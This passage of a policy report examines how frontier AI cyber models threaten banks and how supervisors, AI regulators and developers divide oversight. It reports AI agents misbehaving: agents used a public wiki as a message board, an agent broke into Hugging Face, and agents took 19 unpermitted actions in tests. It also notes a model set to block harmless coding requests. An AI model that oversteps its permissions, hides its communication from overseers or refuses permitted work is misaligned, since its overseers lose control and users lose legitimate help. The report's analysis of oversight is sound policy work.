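| Arrangement | What it shares | Who takes part | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's task force | Uses of AI in cyber defence, and guidance on detecting and stopping attacks | The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the banks' association | Competition, if banks keep their best tools to themselves |
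| Hong Kong's Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks | Threat intelligence | The Hong Kong Monetary Authority and public and private experts | Secrecy, because a bank under attack may not want others to know |
| Japan's working group | A common understanding of the threats | Financial firms, technology firms, government agencies and the central bank | Fear of leaks in such a broad group |
| Britain's CMORG | Guidance and joint work on resilience | Large banks, insurers, market infrastructures and authorities | Membership, because most small firms only see what it publishes |
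| Australia's roundtables | Experience of threats and responses | Financial firms, regulators, an intelligence agency and major suppliers | Competition and confidentiality |
| Gold Eagle (US) | Software flaws | Federal departments, infrastructure operators and open-source organisations | Liability and fear of leaks |

Most of these groups share useful knowledge about threats and defences, but not the specific flaws a bank needs to fix in its own code. Australia has gone furthest in telling banks with access to help the rest. APRA expects organisations with early access to share what they learn, including the models' limitations, with peers and suppliers. McCarthy Hockey said that some of the country's biggest financial institutions had volunteered technical help for smaller companies. By August, according to ASIC, the roundtables were also stressing joint work on mapping dependencies and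 coordinating incident response.

Large banks have some reason to share the flaws they find with small banks, because an intruder could reach them through their connections to those banks. Smaller institutions already rely on intelligence from larger banks, according to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*. Sharing works best for software that both use. Knowing about a flaw in a large bank's own trading system doesn't help a savings bank protect its deposit system, and sharing it would expose the large bank's weakness.

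If the flaw is in shared software, the bank should normally tell the maker first and other banks once a patch exists. Warning more organisations before then makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation that knows about an unpatched flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it. If ten organisations know, the chance of a leak is about 10%. If 200 know, it is about 87%. The PHP flaws leaked in October even though only a small group had been working on them. It would be safer to tell banks early on to restrict access to a certain product without saying what is wrong with it, although a skilled attacker might still work out the flaw.

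### Gold Eagle

The US government's Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws, is more ambitious because it is meant to handle the flaws themselves. President Trump's executive order of 2 June provided for it, and the White House launched it on 14 July. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them, and coordinates repairs across critical infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*). The Treasury, the Department of Defense and the cyber agency CISA take part, and Anthropic has promised to join.

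A central body could prevent a lot of duplicated work. If 50 banks find the same flaw in a product, its maker should receive one well-documented report instead of 50, and every bank should hear about the patch on the same day. The government can also see that a flaw affects power companies and hospitals as well as banks, which a financial supervisor might miss.

However, Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at the launch the government had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect the data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection is the most serious of these omissions, because a collection of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence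 service.

Banks also have a legal reason not to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cyber security lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. If a bank reports a flaw in March and criminals use it in May, customers can argue that the bank knew and did too little. A bank that never looked for the flaw may be in a better legal position, which gives banks a reason not to look. Regulators could agree not to punish a bank for a flaw it reports, provided that it repairs the flaw by an agreed date. Without that condition, a bank could report flaws and then not repair them.

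In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. This would be useful to banks that receive far more patches than they can test. Setting these priorities would require only information about products that many organisations use, not details of a bank's private systems.

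### How widely to give access

Anthropic does not defend narrow access as a permanent policy. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long the restrictions should last.

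The case for starting with a small group is strong. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, criminals would have had it as soon as the makers of operating systems and browsers, who needed time to find flaws and write patches that would protect everyone else. Each new member also brings more employees whose accounts an intruder could steal or a dishonest colleague could sell. A stolen account is less dangerous than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can notice the misuse and close the account.

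But the head start is short. Crisanto and colleagues cite AISI's July 2026 estimate that open models lag by about four to seven months. With a four-month lag, open models would have caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview as early as August. Across the full range, they would catch up with Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. The estimate was almost five months old by December, and the lag may have changed since.

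Delays in access use up much of defenders' lead over attackers. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had waited eight weeks, which is between a quarter and almost half of the lead on Mythos Preview. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, which is 43% of a seven-month lead and 75% of a four-month one. A bank admitted after the lead has run out can still find flaws with the model, but attackers may be searching for them just as effectively.

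Access should therefore start with the makers of widely used software and widen within weeks to market infrastructures, large banks and the suppliers of small banks' main systems. Supervisors know which firms these are and could give developers a list, although developers would be free to ignore it. Developers would also need to give important foreign firms access at the same time as domestic ones, since a failure at a foreign bank can spread to American banks.

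Public models with safeguards can partly substitute for restricted ones. Anthropic sells a product that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to scan code and suggest patches, and the ECB has asked banks to search for even minor flaws with the AI tools they already have. But safeguards make public models less useful for security work. Anthropic set Fable 5 to block many harmless requests as a precaution, and its June update blocks more of them during ordinary coding. Verified access, as in OpenAI's programme, is a reasonable way to spare a bank's security staff these refusals without removing the safeguards for everyone.

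McCarthy Hockey warned firms not to mistake access for resilience. Suppose, for example, that a bank received Mythos 5 in June, found 600 flaws and could repair 50 a month. It would still have 400 unrepaired flaws in October and 250 in January, the earliest and latest dates in AISI's estimate of when open models will catch up. If it could repair 150 a month, it would have finished by October.

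## Dividing the work between financial supervisors and AI regulators

Banks can repair their own code, but they have no say over which models developers train and sell. The EU regulates those decisions by law. The United States and Britain rely mostly on agreements with developers, who also follow their own safety rules. Financial supervisors have no formal role in any of these arrangements, and since May 2026 they have been urging governments to strengthen them.

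### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harm to the public or the economy, not just to the financial system. The law presumes this risk if a developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model, and the European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities. The ESRB notes that the rules apply wherever the developer is based, if it offers the model in the EU or people there use the model's output.

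The developer of such a model has four main duties:

- testing the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assessing and reducing the systemic risks it could cause
- reporting serious incidents to the Commission "without undue delay"
- protecting the model from theft

In 2025, independent experts wrote a code of practice for the Commission that details how developers can comply with the rules. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks, including cyberattacks. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

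Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the law has little effect on a model they keep out of the EU. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview mainly to American organisations in April, so the Commission would have had a weak basis for demanding changes to the model even if its enforcement powers had already begun. A criminal with a stolen American account could still have used the model to attack a European bank.

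Those powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) says this makes Brussels the world's top AI regulator, which is fair if it refers to legal powers. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or have others test it. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. It usually holds talks with the developer first, and it can make any promises from those talks binding.

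*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, that is about €1.1 billion, roughly six times the most a DORA overseer could charge it for six months of obstruction. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

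### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

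More than 30 companies received requests, but most of them had not yet been in informal contact with the office. The Commission said it was in close touch with both OpenAI and Anthropic but, Cornelißen notes, did not say whether either had received a request. This may be an efficient way to deal with cooperative companies, but outsiders cannot tell what the Commission has asked the two developers whose models bank supervisors worry about most.

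The Commission also depends on developers to tell it when something goes wrong. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said it had received an incident report, but a spokesman would not say when. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it. In an earlier incident, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of that incident from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

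On 11 September the spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would sometimes be a poor defence against cyberattacks. The Commission can make a developer stop serving a model to European customers, but European banks' security teams would then lose it while an attacker elsewhere could keep using it. If the model is open, people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies. The power is most useful before a dangerous model spreads, or as a threat to persuade a developer to improve its safeguards for everyone.

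To use the power well, the Commission must be able to judge a model quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Crisanto and colleagues report that the Commission plans to set up a larger capacity for evaluating AI, including its cyber abilities, in 2027. Until then, the Commission will probably rely heavily on developers' tests and outside experts.

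### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The US government considered stricter rules before choosing cooperation with developers. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that leading American developers agreed in May to let government testers examine their models before release. The testers work under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and look for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The government did not say what it would do if a model did badly in the tests. The White House was also considering compulsory approval at the time.

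Later that month, President Trump postponed signing an order. By then officials expected it to create only a voluntary framework, according to a Reuters story republished by Arizona Digital Free Press. Crisanto and colleagues confirm that the order he signed on 2 June contains no licensing or approval requirement for frontier models. According to a blog, fn-post (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a voluntary channel for developers to consult the government before a release, and classified tests of cyber ability, which the National Security Agency would run.

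Ten days after choosing not to license models, the US government used export controls to cut foreign users off from two of them. It can therefore stop a release, but developers have no published standard for judging in advance which models it will allow. A licensing system would be slower and more expensive, but it could give developers and foreign banks more warning.

In Britain, AISI also tests models by agreement. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access before release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed in time. This is good evidence that developers will fix specific problems that a competent tester points out, but much weaker evidence that they would delay a valuable product for months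 because AISI thought it too dangerous.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, considers this a serious gap. In July it called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute praised AISI's technical skill but found its work disconnected from regulatory action.

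Later that month AISI ran 122 cyber tests of agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 actions the agents were not allowed to take. It found no resulting real-world harm. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

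### Developers' own safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework describing abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company intends to have before releasing such a model. Each company judges whether its own model has reached the dangerous level, and it can rewrite its framework.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview shows that a developer may give up some sales for safety, but it did not bind other developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later, with safeguards, and the two models did about equally well on AISI's expert-level tasks. A financial supervisor therefore could not have relied on Anthropic's caution to keep similar models off the market for long.

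Some laws now give these frameworks some legal force. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, which can check whether they follow it. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, but the published frameworks give prosecutors specific commitments to enforce.

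Drawing on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also suggested combining tests before release with gradual deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release. This is sensible because tests cannot reveal everything a model will do. Under this approach, the most important safety decisions may come after release, when only the developer can see most of what users are doing.

### One attack in six stages

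A hypothetical attack illustrates the limits of each authority's responsibility. An American developer trains a model and releases it worldwide. Criminals buy stolen access to the model and use it to find a flaw in a program that 60 European banks run to process payment messages. They break into one of these banks on a Friday evening, and by Saturday morning its customers cannot make payments.

| Stage | Who has a duty | Who can inspect | Who can stop it |
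|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer trains the model | The developer, under the AI Act if it plans to sell in the EU | The Commission; AISI and CAISI by agreement | The developer |
| 2. The developer releases it | The developer, under the AI Act | The Commission; AISI and CAISI by agreement | The developer; the Commission within the EU; the US government for foreign users |
| 3. Criminals misuse it | The developer, which must limit serious risks and report serious incidents | The developer; police; the Commission afterwards | The developer, by closing accounts; police, by arresting the criminals |
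| 4. They find a flaw in shared software | The software's maker in some cases; each bank for its own systems | Financial overseers at designated suppliers | The maker, with a patch; each bank, by installing it or disconnecting |
| 5. They break into a bank | The bank | Its supervisor | The bank; its supervisor can order repairs |
| 6. Payments stop | The bank and the payment system's operator | The supervisor and central bank | The bank and operator, by restoring service |

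A developer's duties under the AI Act can begin before a model is finished, because the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can then ask questions, but it can restrict only the model's place on the EU market, not its training. A bank supervisor has no role during training or at release, even if it has good reason to believe that banks need another month to prepare.

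The developer matters most in cases of misuse, because it can see what users ask the model to do and can close suspicious accounts. If criminals downloaded an open model instead, police would have to find the people running it.

Financial supervision starts to help once the criminals find the flaw. Supervisors can require the 60 banks to install a patch quickly, and overseers can question the program's maker if they have designated it as a critical supplier. If they have not, they must rely on other laws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, was due to require makers to report exploited flaws within 24 hours from September 2026. Most of its other duties start in December 2027, and it largely exempts volunteers who write open-source software.

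Once the criminals are inside the bank, financial supervisors and the central bank have strong powers that no AI regulator has. Supervisors can demand information at once and order the bank to repair its systems. When payments stop, the central bank can lend to other banks that are short of cash and ask operators to keep payment systems open for longer.

Strong defences at banks can partly make up for weak controls on models, but doing so is difficult. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks. The developer's safeguards block 90% of them, patches block half of the rest, and banks' other defences stop 80% of those that remain. Ten attacks succeed. Without the developer's safeguards, 100 would succeed, and banks' other defences would have to stop 98% instead of 80% to bring the number back to ten. If a stronger model is also better at evading banks' defences, even that improvement would not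 be enough. Raising the share these defences stop from 80% to 90% would still halve the number of successful attacks, whichever model the criminals used.

The imagined attack could also produce three separate reports in the EU. The bank would report to its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major. The software maker would report the flaw to cyber security authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting it. Under the code of practice, the AI developer would have up to two days after learning that its model was involved to tell the AI Office about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but it might never learn of the model's involvement. The authorities need an agreed way to combine such reports quickly, or the bank supervisor may spend the weekend treating the incident as one bank's problem while the other 59 use the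 same flawed program.

### Financial authorities press for testing before release

In late May Bailey said that a supervisor could not solve the problem by dealing only with its own country's banks, because banks are "so heavily interconnected" (Reuters, on London South East). On 7 July the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called for continued close coordination between countries (Bailey, 2026, *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*). Two days later he told the MP Meg Hillier, in a letter published by the Bank, that some restriction of access to the most powerful models was an important way to manage the risk.

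He also told MPs on 14 July that each of these models is replaced by a more powerful one after two or three months, and that developers expect open versions to make access much harder to restrict (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). This is an argument for testing models before release, since authorities may be unable to restrict an open model once it is available.

Bailey (2026) made his clearest request in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, which rejected an article's claim that the Bank's cyber defences were unsophisticated. He said the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment. He did not address the hardest questions, which a central bank is not in a position to settle: who would run the tests, what result would count as a failure, and whether anybody could then block the release.

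As FSB chair, Bailey raised the issue with the G20 in a two-page letter that the FSB published on 31 August. He warned that many countries still have no established procedures for overseeing how developers build and release the most advanced models (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). He called support for safe release a priority for financial stability and economic growth (Wealth Professional, *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*). The letter also lists many tasks for financial firms, including being able to rebuild critical systems from empty machines (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026).

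The Financial Stability Board (2026) said it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise. It cannot require tests, but its members include finance ministries, which can raise the issue with the rest of their governments. Its members come from 24 jurisdictions, including the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. This makes it a useful place to seek agreement, although the ministries that attend usually do not decide AI policy.

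In its July report, the ESRB said that the interpretation and enforcement of the AI Act offered "possible avenues" for addressing some of its concerns. It did not say which power the Commission should use, and its brief suggestion lacks the force of a formal ESRB recommendation. A more useful request would be for the AI Office to ask every developer of a systemic-risk model how it has tested the model against the kinds of software that banks use.

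Governments and developers have moved in the direction Bailey wants, but little of this seems to be due to him. Narayan's remarks and the Commission's warning about recalls both followed incidents with AI agents. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an independent testing body on 14 July, more than six weeks before the letter to the G20. More than 1,300 technology employees signed an open letter warning that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. Financial authorities may contribute most by showing finance ministers that model releases affect the economy as well as national security.

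### Borrowing from bank supervision

Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis has proposed a body to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. It would be led by the United States, funded by the AI industry and modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Testing might be voluntary at first and later become a condition for offering a model in the United States. The proposal also covers foreign and open models, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*.

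FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The voluntary version of Hassabis's body would lack most of these features. Industry funding could help the body hire skilled testers, but a developer that disliked a result could ignore it or leave, because membership would not be compulsory.

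Anthropic has instead borrowed the idea of resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large American banks throughout the year. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to these examiners.

| | METR staff at Anthropic | Resident bank examiners |
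|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, because Anthropic agreed to it | Wide access to records and staff, because the law requires it |
| Employer | A nonprofit | A government agency |
| Right to publish | METR can publish, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Findings about a bank are normally confidential |
| After a bad finding | Anthropic decides what to do | The agency can order repairs and impose fines |

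The comparison is fairest for access. People who work inside a company can notice things that a visitor with a list of questions would miss, such as a safety team losing an argument about a release date. But Anthropic gave this access voluntarily and can presumably end it, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

METR can publish more freely than a bank examiner. Bank supervisors keep most findings secret because news of a weakness could cause customers to withdraw their money. Secrecy works tolerably well for them because they can order the bank to fix the weakness. METR cannot give orders, so its influence depends on whether customers, journalists and governments react to what it publishes. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, which makes the arrangement more valuable than ordinary consulting. Even narrow redactions could matter, though, if they remove details a reader would need to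 judge a danger.

In November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now works inside two competing developers and could compare their practices, much as the ECB compares banks' plans, if its agreements allow it to use what it learns at one company when judging the other.

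Even bank examiners find it hard to stay independent. They may come to see problems from the bank's point of view or hope to work there later, so American regulators rotate lead examiners and limit how soon some can take jobs at banks they supervised. METR's staff face similar pressures, and the company they are evaluating controls their access.

Legal powers also help only if supervisors use them. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed and that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners let problems accumulate even though they could give orders, so governments should not be very reassured by evaluators who can only write reports.

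Banks and AI developers also differ in ways that make the method harder to copy. A bank that takes too much risk may fail, so its owners have some interest in listening to examiners, whereas a developer can remain profitable while criminals use its model to harm others. Examiners have standard measures of a bank's health, such as its capital ratio, but nobody has an equivalent number for a model. If Bailey is right that models last two or three months, an annual examination would cover four to six generations.

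The EU could back embedded evaluators with legal force. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and fine a developer that refuses them access. The experts could still work much as METR does, but they would report serious findings to an authority that can order changes. This would probably require more evaluators than exist now, and they would need protection from the pressures that bank examiners face.

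### Sector supervision and rules for developers

Since 2023, Britain has regulated AI mainly through existing regulators, each in its own sector. There are good reasons to do the same with cyber risk in finance. Supervisors know which payment services matter most, can already inspect banks, and can act without a new law. An AI regulator that finds a model dangerous will not know which bank would run out of cash first. Measures at banks also work against open models and models from hostile states, which no British or European AI regulator can control.

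The approach is less convincing as a substitute for rules on developers. It makes banks and their customers pay to defend against products that other companies sell, which gives those companies less reason to spend money on safeguards. It also protects finance better than the rest of the economy. Hospitals and small manufacturers have no supervisor with the ECB's powers, and their failures can still affect banks. Bailey told Hillier that the financial system depends on energy and telecoms companies, whose defences the Bank of England does not supervise.

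Critics also argue that visible work by financial supervisors lets governments put off harder decisions about developers. A minister can point to stress tests and letters to banks as proof that the government is acting. On 14 July the MP Bobby Dean asked Bailey whether he still thought, as many regulators did before Mythos, that existing risk frameworks were adequate for AI. Bailey distinguished between cyberattacks and banks' own use of AI but did not say whether the frameworks were adequate.

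The evidence that one kind of regulation displaces the other is weak. The EU has detailed rules for both banks and AI developers. The United States has regulated both lightly, apart from export controls. Only Britain fits the critics' description, with strong supervision of banks and voluntary testing of models. Its government has other reasons for avoiding rules on developers, such as wanting to attract AI companies. Stronger bank defences therefore do not have to delay a law on AI developers, but supervisors should avoid suggesting that these defences make one unnecessary.

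The AI Act currently gives financial supervisors only a small role. National supervisors will check some high-risk AI systems that banks use, such as those that decide who gets a loan, but the EU has postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027. Supervisors have no comparable role for general-purpose models.

Governments could improve cooperation without transferring powers between agencies. The AI Office and AISI could warn financial supervisors confidentially when tests show that a model due for release is much better at cyberattacks. With two weeks' notice, supervisors could tell banks to postpone risky system changes and have more staff available to install patches. In April the US Treasury knew about Mythos early enough to meet bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, while European supervisors heard about it at the same time as everyone else. Developers may worry that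 such warnings would leak their product plans, but bank supervisors already handle information that could move markets. Supervisors also would not need to know the model's name or release date to tell banks to prepare.

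## Firms outside the rules and the limits of supervisors' own capacity

An early warning about a new model helps only the firms that receive it and have somebody free to act on it. Financial supervisors concentrate on large banks, but payments also depend on organisations that they supervise only partly or not at all. Supervisors are also short of people who understand software well enough to check what the firms they do supervise tell them.

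### Finding the gaps

A supervisor can look for gaps by following one service, such as salary payments, from start to finish. An employer may send a file to its bank through a payroll company, which might not appear on a list of licensed firms. The bank then sends the money through a settlement system to an employee's credit union. Every step needs electricity and a telecoms network. For each organisation, the supervisor can ask which cyber rules apply, who can inspect it, whether anyone has tested its recovery, and who would contact it during an attack.

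The table shows the main cyber rules for the groups that supervisors are most likely to miss.

| Group | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller banks | DORA, in proportion to size and risk | Impact tolerances for banks and building societies, but not credit unions | Basic security rules, and notice of serious incidents within 36 hours |
| Funds and other non-bank firms | DORA, except for the smallest fund managers and insurers | Impact tolerances for most insurers and the largest asset managers | Mainly rules on protecting customer data |
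| Crypto firms | DORA, for firms licensed under the EU's crypto law | Mainly money-laundering and advertising rules until October 2027 | Mainly state licences, with detailed cyber rules in New York |
| Energy and telecoms | NIS2, a general cyber security law | Separate rules for each industry | Binding standards for the main power grid, and lighter rules for telecoms |

### Smaller banks and non-bank firms

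The ECB's July letter did not go to the roughly 1,900 smaller euro-area banks, which national authorities rarely select for threat-led penetration tests. In 2020, American regulators wrote their main paper on operational resilience for banks with more than $250 billion in assets and some with more than $100 billion, a group that leaves out most of the country's more than 4,000 banks.

Lighter duties make sense for one small bank, because its failure would do little harm to the financial system, but they are harder to justify if hundreds of small banks rent their main IT system from the same supplier. In July 2024, a ransomware attack on an Indian supplier, C-Edge Technologies, interrupted payments at about 300 small banks. An attacker who wants to disrupt small banks therefore has good reason to start with their supplier.

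Non-bank firms hold about half of the world's financial assets. DORA exempts managers of hedge funds and similar funds with less than €100 million in assets. In June 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made investment advisers and funds set up cyber security programmes. Its remaining rules require a plan for data breaches and notice to affected customers within 30 days, but these measures do little to keep a fund running.

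Criminals can profit by stealing these firms' data or demanding a ransom. In October 2023 an attack on the American mortgage company Mr. Cooper stopped borrowers from making payments online for several days, and the attackers obtained data on 14.7 million people. A bank supervisor would have had no direct authority over the company's recovery.

### Energy and telecoms

Banks can buy generators and a second telecoms connection, but they can't replace a national network. In December 2023 an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, disrupted some cash machines and card terminals that used its network. Hostile states have the strongest reason to attack such companies, because one success can affect many industries at once.

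Energy and telecoms companies have their own regulators, some with strong powers. Britain's telecoms regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for security failures. American rules have become weaker. After Chinese state hackers broke into several phone companies, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks. It withdrew that ruling in November.

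A financial supervisor can ask these regulators to join its crisis exercises. It can also check whether a bank's two telecoms connections really are separate, since two providers may use the same cable.

### Whether attackers will move

Stronger defences at large banks could push criminals towards weaker firms. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 against a large bank succeeds and yields $50 million, while one in 50 against a small bank succeeds and yields $1 million. On average, an attempt on the large bank yields $50,000 and one on the small bank yields $20,000. If the large bank improves its defences so that only one attempt in 5,000 succeeds, the average yield there falls to $10,000 and the small bank becomes the more lucrative target.

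However, if an attempt costs $100, both banks are worth attacking before and after the improvement. When attacks are this cheap, criminals no longer have to choose between targets. They still need people who can turn stolen money into cash, and will probably save those people for the largest thefts whose proceeds are easiest to move, such as thefts from crypto firms. So far this rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors in the autumn fits both explanations.

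### The Binance theft

At the end of October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi FSRA Reviews Binance Controls After $6.34B Hack* (2026), the attackers had been in Binance's systems for months, and some unauthorised transfers continued after the exchange stopped customer withdrawals. All the money came from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. The attackers did not steal the keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. This suggests that they got Binance's own systems to approve the payments.

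Employees of the exchange Binance downloaded malicious files and attended interviews with fake recruiters, and the attackers also hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools. Binance has since rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

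If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence about attackers with frontier models but stronger evidence about the AI that firms run themselves. A tool that can access many systems on an engineer's behalf may give the same access to anyone who takes over the engineer's account.

Abu Dhabi's Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA) authorised Binance's global platform in December 2025. The FSRA's cyber rules took effect on 31 January 2026, nine months before the theft. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cyber risk management in the ADGM*, the rules make boards responsible for cyber risk and require firms to keep an inventory of their technology, test their defences and report material incidents within 24 hours. Binance therefore already had to follow rules much like a bank's, but the FSRA had had less than a year to check whether it complied.

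A threat-led penetration test might have helped, because testers could have tried the same fake-recruiter approach. But even under DORA, a newly authorised firm might not have had one yet.

A limit on hot wallets would have been a more direct protection, but such limits apply to crypto firms and have no equivalent for banks. Hong Kong requires licensed exchanges to keep 98% of customers' crypto offline, and Japan requires 95%. Under Hong Kong's limit, an exchange would need to hold about $317 billion of customers' crypto to keep $6.34 billion in hot wallets. Such a limit works only if attackers can't also trigger transfers from the offline wallets.

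Higher capital requirements would probably have changed little for customers this time, because Binance says it replaced the stolen assets from its own funds and reserves. A smaller exchange might not have been able to do so. *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that customers had withdrawn $5 billion by 2 November. A solvent bank facing such withdrawals could borrow from its central bank, and deposit insurance would give many of its customers less reason to leave, but a crypto exchange normally has neither form of support.

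Binance says about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, has been frozen or intercepted, though it may not all have been recovered. It also won an order from an Abu Dhabi court to freeze $6.5 billion in assets (Varghese, *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*). But the thieves could move money through decentralised finance, programs that exchange crypto without a company in the middle. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *DeFi Accountability Issues Exposed By Binance Hack* say this can put stolen assets beyond the reach of freezing powers. Bank-style rules for exchanges would not stop thieves from using decentralised finance in this way.

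The FSRA is now reviewing how Binance governs itself, approves and supervises outside suppliers, and divides crypto between hot and cold wallets.

### Supervisors' own use of AI

Many authorities know little about how the firms they supervise use AI. The main international evidence is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026 by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities, 352 financial firms and 146 companies that sell AI to them. Authorities rated their own use of AI on a five-step scale, described what they used it for, and said which data they collected from firms.

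| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Advanced use of AI | 20% of authorities and 40% of financial firms |
| Advanced use, by type of economy | 33% of authorities in advanced economies and 10% in emerging ones |
| Using or piloting AI to oversee cyber risk and operational resilience | 20 of 106 authorities, with only three fully using it |
| Collecting data on firms' adoption of AI | 24%, while 43% had no plans to start within two years |
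| Collecting data on dependence on AI suppliers | 18% |
| Collecting data on AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13%, while 44% had no plans to start |
| Collecting data on AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% |

Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* cited the results as a reason to doubt that authorities could monitor the risks from models like Mythos. The figures on data collection support this concern better than the comparison with firms' use of AI does. A supervisor can inspect a bank's backups without using AI, but it will struggle to find shared weaknesses if it collects no data on them.

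Participation in the survey was voluntary, and nobody checked the answers independently. Only two of the 130 authorities were from North America, so the results show almost nothing about American supervision. The researchers finished collecting answers about ten weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some authorities have probably started collecting data since, and the ECB now has its banks' action plans.

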